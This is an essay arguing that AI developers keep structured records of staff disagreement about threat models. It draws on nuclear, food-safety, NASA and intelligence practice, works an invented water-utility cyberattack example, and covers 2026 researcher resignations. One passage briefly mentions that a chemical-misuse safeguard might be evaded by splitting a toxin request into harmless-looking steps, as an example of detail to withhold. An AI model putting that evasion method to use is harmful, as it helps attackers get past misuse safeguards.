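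In DPO-2013-002, Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that new findings about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant was operating outside its licence. The panel disagreed. The agency rejected Peck's appeal in September 2014 and then released the file. The dispute was largely about which of the plant's earthquake standards applied to the new findings, so better measurements of the faults would not have settled it.

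Few people use the procedure for disagreeing with settled positions. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) estimates from the case numbers that NRC staff, who number in the thousands, file fewer than a dozen differing opinions a year.

Fear is part of the reason. NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes an internal study of reprisals against staff who raise concerns. In a 2015 survey, about 62% of employees said they were willing to use the two procedures and about 15% said they were not. Of those unwilling, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. About a third of all employees thought using the procedures harmed a person's career, and about half did not know.

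Some employees who feared reprisal may have been right. In 2010, the agency's inspector general found that several employees' performance ratings had fallen right after they refused to concur, but could not establish that the refusals were the cause. The internal study found only about five reports of reprisal in three years, which could mean that reprisals were rare or that people were afraid to report them. Lochbaum, a nuclear safety campaigner, obtained an uncensored page showing that everyone who answered a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing opinions reported negative consequences, though he concedes that "everyone" may have been a single person.

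Staff may also doubt that dissent achieves anything. *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of US agencies' dissent procedures by the watchdog group POGO, found few public examples of dissent leading to a change or a serious rethink. A developer could help by publishing cases where an objection changed a safeguard or an estimate.

### Minority opinions at the European Food Safety Authority

The European Food Safety Authority advises the European Union on risks from food. Its panels, made up mostly of outside scientists, can adopt an opinion by majority vote. A 2002 EU law requires the authority to record minority opinions and publish them with the majority's, so managers can't keep a dissent internal.

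In 2010, one panel kept its safe daily limit for bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics, at 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. One member agreed that newer animal studies were too weak to support a different limit, but thought they raised enough doubt to make the existing limit temporary. This is a useful kind of dissent because the member identified the evidence, accepted part of the majority's reasoning and asked for a specific change.

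The authority cut the limit to 4 micrograms in 2015 and called it temporary. In 2023 it cut the limit again, to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction. These cuts show why it is worth keeping a minority's reasons where later assessors can find them, although they relied on later studies and methods and so do not prove that the dissenter was right in 2010.

The European Medicines Agency disagreed with the 2023 limit. EU law requires the agency and the body that set the limit to resolve such a dispute or publish a joint document explaining it, and they published one. An AI developer and an outside reviewer could also publish a joint document explaining their disagreements. Readers of METR's reviews of Anthropic currently have to compare separate documents to work out what the two still disagree about.

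### The fields of a record

A record for an AI threat model could combine these procedures with what researchers have learned about finding cruxes:

| Field | What to write | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in dispute | The exact sentence, with the document, version and page | Nuclear regulator |
| Positions | Each side's probability or grade, and how many people hold it | Intelligence estimates of Soviet missiles |
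| Reasons | The facts both sides accept, then each side's argument in its own words | NASA |
| Crux | A question whose answer would change at least one side's mind | Adversarial collaboration on AI risk |
| Evidence that would settle it | A test or observation, with each side's prediction of the result | Adversarial collaboration on AI risk |
| Effect on the decision | What the developer would do differently if the minority were right | Nuclear regulator |
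| Decision | Who decided, what they chose and why | NASA and the nuclear regulator |
| Dissenter | A name, a role, or a go-between who knows the name | Nuclear regulator and food safety authority |
| Review date | A date or event that reopens the entry | Nuclear regulator's deadlines for follow-up work |

Both sides should record their predictions before anyone runs the test. Otherwise, either can explain away an awkward result. The minority should write its own argument, as dissenting intelligence agencies do in footnotes. Both sides should agree on the facts first, because that makes it harder for either to argue about something else.

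The decision field should record what the decision-maker believes separately from the risk they are willing to accept, so that readers can tell which one led to the decision. One decision-maker might write, "I think the minority is probably wrong, but I am delaying the release because the harm would be irreversible." Another might agree with the minority about the danger and release the model anyway.

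Deciding how to identify the dissenter is the hardest part. Names help readers judge an objection, but the nuclear regulator's surveys suggest that requiring them would discourage some people from dissenting. A developer could publish a role, such as "a biosecurity specialist on the staff", and give the name only to a board member or an outside go-between. If the company has only one biosecurity specialist, that description would identify them, so the public version should describe the role more broadly. The developer also has to decide how much of the entry to publish, since a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker.

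### Wording disputes and small disagreements

If two reviewers disagree only about a word such as "significant", and agree once the author defines it in numbers, the assessment doesn't need a dissent record. But the definition may still matter if the company has promised to act when a model gives attackers significant help. In that case, the record should give both readings, what each would require the company to do, and who chose between them.

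Some disagreements are too small for a separate entry. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of training slides, requires a dissent to have a sound rationale, be important enough for senior managers to review, and come with a request for a formal record. Remarks such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" do not qualify. A dissent can be important without involving danger to life. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) explains that a dissent can concern the good of an individual project, as well as safety or the whole agency.

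A disagreement about a threat model deserves an entry if the developer would change its decision, a safeguard or its confidence level should the minority be right. When the threshold is a 1% probability, a dispute between 0.2% and 0.3% usually needs only a reported range. A dispute between 0.2% and 0.9% probably deserves an entry even though both figures are below the threshold, because a slightly more capable AI model could cross it. A disagreement probably also deserves an entry when two people give the same probability but expect different kinds of attack, since each kind might call for a different safeguard.

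Other objections can go in a short internal list, which someone should check before each new report. If several people keep raising the same small point, it may be more important than it looked. The author should not have the final say on which objections are too small for an entry, because they may be about the author's own work. A dissenter who still wants an entry after discussing the objection should get one, perhaps limited to one page.

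A quick check that both sides understand the system can also prevent unnecessary entries. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a reviewer at the nuclear regulator who misunderstood a system's safety design and escalated a non-existent problem to a division director. The alliance is an advocacy group that wants faster licensing, so it has a reason to emphasise wasted effort, but the same check could help when an AI reviewer objects to a safeguard without knowing how it works.

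### An invented example

The following case is invented. Nine reviewers estimate the yearly chance that someone will use a company's new model in a cyberattack that cuts off water to at least 100,000 people for a day. Six say 0.2% and three say 4%. The company has promised stronger safeguards if the chance is above 1%.

The mean is about 1.5% and the median is 0.2%, so the company would have to act if it used the mean but not if it used the median. Its head of safety adopts the majority's figure but restricts access to the model while the company runs a test. Ten teams without specialist knowledge will use the model to attack a replica of a water utility's network. The reviewers agree in advance to look at whether at least three teams get into the control system. The minority gives this an 80% chance and the majority 10%, so it is eight times as likely if the minority is right as it is if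 the majority is right.

Four teams succeed. The entry changes as follows:

| Field | Entry on 1 March | Entry on 15 May |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in dispute | The yearly chance of the attack is below 1% (risk report, version 1, page 12) | Same claim; version 2 withdraws it |
| Positions | Six reviewers say 0.2%; three say 4% | Original estimates stay in the record |
| Reasons | Majority: attackers need experts in control equipment. Minority: the model can replace those experts | Both arguments stay, with a note on the test |
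| Crux | Can non-specialists with the model get into the control system? | In the replica, four of ten teams could |
| Evidence that would settle it | At least three of ten teams succeed. Minority expects this with 80% probability, majority with 10% | The result favours the minority by eight to one |
| Effect on the decision | If the minority is right, the model needs stronger safeguards | The company must now add them |
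| Decision | Head of safety adopts 0.2% because no known attack of this kind has succeeded without experts, but allows only vetted customers until the test | Head of safety adopts 3.2% because of the test, and keeps the restriction until the safeguards are ready |
| Dissenter | Two named outside reviewers and one employee, whose name a board member holds | No change |
| Review date | When the test ends, or 1 June at the latest | Before the next model's release |

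To get the new figure, the head of safety starts by giving the minority view a weight of one third, in line with the number of reviewers who hold it. That is the same as odds of 1 to 2. The test result multiplies the odds by eight:

1/2 × 8 = 4, or odds of 4 to 1

The minority view now has a weight of four fifths, and the new mean is:

4/5 × 4% + 1/5 × 0.2% = 3.24%

The median of the nine original estimates is still 0.2%, because nobody has changed their answer. A company that used only that median would learn nothing from its own test unless it asked the reviewers again.

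If fewer than three teams had succeeded, the minority's weight would have fallen to one tenth under the same predictions, and the mean to about 0.6%. The head of safety could then have lifted the restriction, with the reason recorded in the entry.

The starting weight of one third comes only from a headcount, but changing it makes little difference to the result here. Someone who had given the minority a 5% chance of being right would raise that to about 30% after the test and estimate the risk at about 1.3%, still above the threshold.

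The calculation assumes that one of the two groups is right and that the replica resembles a real water company. If the true figure is between 0.2% and 4%, or if real networks have defences that the replica lacked, 3.2% could be too high. A reviewer who believes this should be able to add a new dissent to the May entry, with a prediction for the next test.

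## What developers would gain and risk by recording dissent

In the invented water-supply case, three reviewers' objection restricted the company's sales for two and a half months, and the company then had to pay for stronger safeguards. A developer that agrees to keep dissent records will want something in return for costs like these. Supporters promise better decisions, earlier warning of weak assumptions, help for outside reviewers and a fairer assignment of blame when a judgment proves wrong.

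### Better group decisions

Disagreement can free other people to think for themselves. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about 37% of the time. When one actor disagreed with the others by giving an answer even further from the truth, the error rate fell to 9%. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power comes from being unanimous, so one challenger can weaken it even by being wrong.

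If any challenge helps, a company could appoint a devil's advocate. Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters in an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018). Participants discussed a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two of the others also wanted a low award. The third either agreed, sincerely wanted a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used the same arguments.

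When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view. In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) measured the number and quality of participants' solutions. The sincere dissenter worked better than all three versions of the devil's advocate they tried, including one whose real opinion matched the assigned role.

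Later experiments with real discussions support the same conclusion. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and let them choose articles to read before making a decision. Groups that agreed from the start mostly chose articles that supported their preference. Including someone who really disagreed reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. In 2006, Schulz-Hardt and other colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision that they could get right only by combining what each member knew. Groups that initially agreed on a wrong candidate almost never chose the best one. Groups that began divided chose the best candidate more often, even when every member initially preferred a wrong one.

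Devil's advocates still have some value. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate's critique than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared 25 groups working on a complex planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those that debated two opposing plans, but took longer.

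All these experiments tested disagreement during a discussion, and none tested a written record. A record can improve a decision only if it makes people readier to object before the decision, so its timing matters. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found in 1955 that people who wrote down their own answer before hearing the group's were less likely to conform. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability found that people think more self-critically if they learn beforehand that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. People who learn this after committing to a view tend to defend it. A developer should collect written estimates before the meeting. If it asks for objections after announcing the release date, people will probably just give better arguments for the views they already held.

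### Warnings, reviews and blame

Recorded dissent has sometimes identified a weak assumption early. In October 2002, most US intelligence agencies thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, which had the most expertise in centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for something else, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The US invaded Iraq five months later, and investigators then concluded that the tubes were for rockets. Readers of the classified estimate had been warned before the invasion, but the warning did not stop it, and some supporters had other reasons for wanting to invade.

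To learn how often such warnings are right, a developer would have to keep every dissent, including those that prove wrong, and check them later.

The benefit to outside reviewers is clearer. METR learned of the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey only by writing to the company. With a list of disputed claims, reviewers could start where insiders see problems. But the list could also distract them from errors that everyone inside shares, like the unanimous misjudgment about missiles in Cuba. Reviewers should therefore set aside some time for claims that nobody disputed.

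A record also helps people work out why a judgment failed, because people remember their own forecasts badly. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When the students later tried to recall their answers, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had happened. An executive who overruled a warning may sincerely remember taking it seriously, and the person who gave it may remember being more certain than they were.

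The record can also protect the executive. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed that people judge the same decision more harshly if it turns out badly. An entry written at the time lets an investigator see whether the executive had good reasons to reject the objection. The entry does not remove the bias, though, and an overruled dissent will look wiser after an accident than it did before.

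### Where dissent went in 2026

AI researchers had plenty to say about risk in 2026, and much of it reached the public through letters, social media and resignations.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the letter was not a dissent from company leadership. It argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and an entry in one company's risk report could not remove that pressure.

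Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after about three years there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote on X. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but felt they had to get there first. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, but did not call it fake. Coxon also did not think private companies should decide alone whether to build such systems.

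In an interview reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but worried that it would have to cut corners later. This is mainly a dispute about acceptable risk and who gets to accept it. A dissent record could have included this disagreement, but Coxon might have resigned anyway.

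Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that he also judged current models to be low-risk. The two views are compatible because his estimate covers all developers' AI systems over ten years, while a risk report covers one company's existing models. Anthropic's reports therefore had no obvious place for his estimate. A developer could include such estimates by adding a claim about longer-term risk that gives the range of staff estimates.

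*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Coxon accused many executives and senior researchers of choosing sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private. *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (Egypt Independent, 2026, summarising a *New York Times* report) quotes an employee who wrote in an internal chat that this was "what we’ve all been saying". About a dozen people at OpenAI, Meta and Google described organising through internal channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. There was therefore dissent at these companies, but no public account of how many people shared it or how management had answered.

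Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment on Coxon's posts. Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Amodei and other chief executives called for an industry-wide slowdown that month.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, which became public in early October, is the case closest to threat documentation. Robinson had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic*, Robinson called the company's culture broken and argued that it should adopt the rigour of a nuclear plant. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson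 as saying that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as the systems improve. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, and Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that the company had delayed a model release over safety concerns.

Robinson does not think the problem is a missing rule, so a new form would not have resolved that complaint. A record could still have included part of it. OpenAI and Robinson could each have predicted how many serious incidents the next few releases would cause, and readers could then have compared the predictions with what happened.

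### Whether open disagreement lowers trust

Executives may worry that readers will trust a risk report less if it includes disagreement, and experiments on science communication give them some reason to. In a 2020 review of these experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that telling people that experts disagree often had negative effects, while giving them a numerical range usually had neutral or positive ones. In a 2014 survey experiment, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest scientific dissent reduced Americans' support for environmental policy.

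But the effect on people's own beliefs may be small. In a 2022 study, Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments that tested the opposite message, that scientists agree, on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. Hearing this message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations but moved their own beliefs by only 0.12. If news of disagreement works the same way in reverse, readers will notice the division without changing their minds much about the danger.

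Readers also differ in how they explain a disagreement. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues asked Americans in 2017 why experts might disagree about 56 forecasts. People with less education were more likely to blame incompetence, while more educated people more often blamed the complexity of the subject. People who thought they knew the subject well tended to suspect financial or ideological bias. An AI company has an obvious financial interest, so readers may suspect bias in its report whether or not the report mentions a disagreement.

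Replying to the dissent may help. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of persuasion research found that messages that raised and answered an opposing argument were slightly more persuasive, and more credible, than one-sided messages. Messages that raised the argument without answering it were less persuasive. But a developer should not choose a format only because it is persuasive. If disclosing a division makes readers less confident in a claim that experts doubt, the lower confidence may be justified.

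False balance is a more serious problem, because it makes a weak minority view look as well supported as a strong majority judgment. In 2016, Derek Koehler showed people how many experts agreed or disagreed with various statements. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side found it harder to tell lopsided disputes from close ones, even though they could see the exact counts. Adding a count such as "eight to one" to an entry will therefore not always prevent false balance.

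Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested a remedy on 2,167 Americans in 2017. They used a real petition that claims more than 31,000 scientists reject human-caused climate change. The petition lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 9 percentage points. It also almost cancelled the 20-point gain from a statement that 97% of climate scientists agree. People kept about 13 points of that gain when they first saw a detailed warning about the petition, which explained, for instance, that fewer than 1% of its signatories had a background in climate science. A dissent record should likewise describe the quality of each side's evidence before presenting the arguments, and it can include objections based on a hunch if it labels them that way.

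### Lawsuits and investors

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Suppose someone uses a model to make a poison, and the victims learn from those documents that the developer overruled a biologist who had warned about it. Their lawyers can argue that the company knew of the danger and went ahead, which may persuade a jury to award extra damages as punishment.

A company cannot rely on the courts to keep its internal criticism private. In 1992, the federal appeals court that covers California refused to let a cruise company withhold its routine safety reviews from an injured worker, reasoning that companies have good cause to do such reviews anyway. Sending every objection through lawyers would not guarantee privacy either, because legal privilege protects requests for legal advice but not ordinary safety facts.

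But staff already object in emails and chats, and courts can demand those too. Without a record, the victims' lawyers might find the biologist's angry message and nothing from the person who overruled the objection. An entry with a careful reply at least shows that someone considered the warning. If the reply is careless, the entry will make the company's position worse, so companies have a reason to write better replies.

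Investors can also sue if a company misleads them. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about opinions in the documents for such sales, the US Supreme Court gave an example that closely resembles a dissent record. A company says it believes a practice is legal but does not disclose that one junior lawyer had doubts, when six more senior colleagues had approved the practice. The court said this omission would not be misleading, even if the junior lawyer proved right. A company that did not disclose objections from most of its senior experts would have a much weaker defence.

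Regulators might use a record of dissent to demand stronger safeguards. Sometimes they should, but a company that expects punishment for every honest entry will stop recording dissent. US hospitals faced a similar problem, and a 2005 law lets them report errors to approved safety organisations while largely keeping those reports out of lawsuits, though patients can still obtain their medical records. Lawmakers could give AI dissent records the same kind of protection without hiding test results or evidence of what happened.

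### Attackers and selective quotation

Publishing a detailed objection can help an attacker find a weakness. If an employee writes that a safeguard fails when users split a request for a toxin into harmless-looking steps, the developer should publish only a summary, such as "the safeguard against chemical misuse may be easier to evade than the report claims". An outside reviewer who sees the full text can check whether the summary is fair. Developers could abuse this exception to hide embarrassing weaknesses, since almost any weakness might help an attacker.

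People will quote a record of dissent selectively, as they did in 2026. In the July letter, employees asked for tools that could slow AI development, but the summary in ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes them as urging the government to slow it. The summary in The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* describes Hubinger as warning that the company believes AI "could kill all humans" within a decade. Hubinger gave that timeframe only in a personal estimate, and the summary omits the probability. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the fears of AI's builders to support a planned bill to pause development.

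These quotations came from a letter and a few posts, so withholding a dissent record does not prevent misquotation. A developer can make it harder by putting the claim, its probability and the time period in a single sentence, and stating whose view it is.

### Small teams, self-protection and delay

Even if a go-between keeps the dissenter's name confidential, colleagues can often guess it from the subject. The company can publish several entries together so that the date does not reveal who wrote each one. If the team is very small, the company may have to withhold some entries from the public.

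The law offers these dissenters limited help. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing certain safety risks if they report what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to the person who used it. An objection that an estimate should be 0.9% and not 0.2% might not qualify for protection. A developer that wants such objections therefore needs its own rule against retaliation, especially since fear of reprisal kept some of the nuclear regulator's staff from using its procedures.

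Some researchers can speak freely without such a record. In *AI's rebellion phase*, Fried and Mills (2026) describe a small group of highly paid scientists who criticise company strategy online and strongly influence it. A record would matter more to a junior analyst or a contractor, who has fewer followers and can less easily afford to resign.

Some people will file objections to protect themselves. An engineer who objects to all 50 of a company's releases will have warned about the one that goes wrong. The company can detect such blanket objections by asking for probabilities. If the engineer gives every release a 30% chance of a serious incident and one incident occurs, the average squared error is 0.098, against 0.020 for a colleague who says 2% every time. Catastrophes are too rare to score this way, so the company would have to score predictions about tests and smaller incidents.

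Writing entries takes time, and a dissenter could use the process to stall a release. The company can set a deadline for the reply and publish with the dispute still open, as Anthropic did with its 2025 pilot report. It should decide in advance which disputes are serious enough to hold up a release, because otherwise the people who want the release will be tempted to call every dispute minor.

### Three levels of disclosure

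A developer does not have to choose between full publication and secrecy. Each level of disclosure removes some risks and leaves others:

| Who can read the record | Risks it removes or reduces | Risks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Selected staff and the board | Help to attackers; selective quotation and false balance in public, unless someone leaks the record | Lawsuits, exposure to colleagues, self-protective objections, delay, and management ignoring the record |
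| Regulators or outside reviewers as well | Most help to attackers and most selective quotation; also makes it harder for management to ignore a dissent | Lawsuits, action by regulators, wider exposure of the dissenter, delay |
| The public | Suspicion that the company is hiding objections; a leak that reveals the dissent without the reply | All the risks above except secrecy, unless the company edits the public version |

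An internal record can improve a decision, but outsiders have to trust that anyone reads it. Sharing the record with reviewers solves much of this problem only if the reviewers can speak about it. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators published because the companies were worried about trade secrets. Sharing also carries a legal risk, since most US appeals courts have held that a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to the government can no longer withhold it from private opponents in lawsuits.

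A developer would probably do best to keep a full internal record, give outside reviewers access to it, and publish a short entry for each dispute that could change a release decision or a safeguard. Each entry would give the disputed claim, the competing estimates, a summary of the reasons and the developer's reply. The developer should also publish the number of entries it withheld and let a reviewer confirm the count. Readers would then know, for example, that three objections about biological weapons exist, even if they cannot read them.

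### Whether other institutions' experience transfers

A unanimous report from an AI company's experts is weaker evidence than agreement among rival intelligence agencies. The company's experts work for the same chief executive, and many own shares in the company. Intelligence agencies also had a financial interest in their answers, but in the missile-gap dispute the Air Force's interests conflicted with the Army's and Navy's, and none of the other agency heads depended on the Air Force for a job.

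IPCC authors could threaten to resign over a paragraph because they are volunteers with jobs elsewhere. An AI researcher who resigns gives up much more. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of Coxon's shares in the company would have vested, though Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI.

People sometimes speak out despite the commercial stake. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, publicly warned of human extinction while their employer was preparing to sell shares. Marks, speaking personally, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. VandeHei and Allen report that critics read such warnings as advertising for powerful products. The two journalists take the warnings seriously but call them "impossible to validate or appraise". A specific entry with a prediction would be easier to check, whatever motive a reader suspects.

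The rules for writing a good dissent transfer quite well to developers. They can let dissenters choose their own words, as the intelligence agencies do, and rate the evidence separately from the level of agreement among experts, as the IPCC does. But following these rules does not give a developer the independence that made those records credible, so it has to come from outside, for example from a reviewer who can publish without permission.

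A drug regulator has published its internal dissent even when a company's fortunes depended on the decision. In 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, over the objections of its own reviewers, who doubted that a tiny increase in a muscle protein was likely to help patients. One senior official, Ellis Unger, appealed to the agency's head, who let the approval stand. The agency published the memos from both sides on its website, where doctors and investors could read the case against the drug. Publishing the dispute was easier for the agency than it would be for an AI developer, because the agency was not selling the drug, while a developer's chief executive both settles the argument and sells the model.
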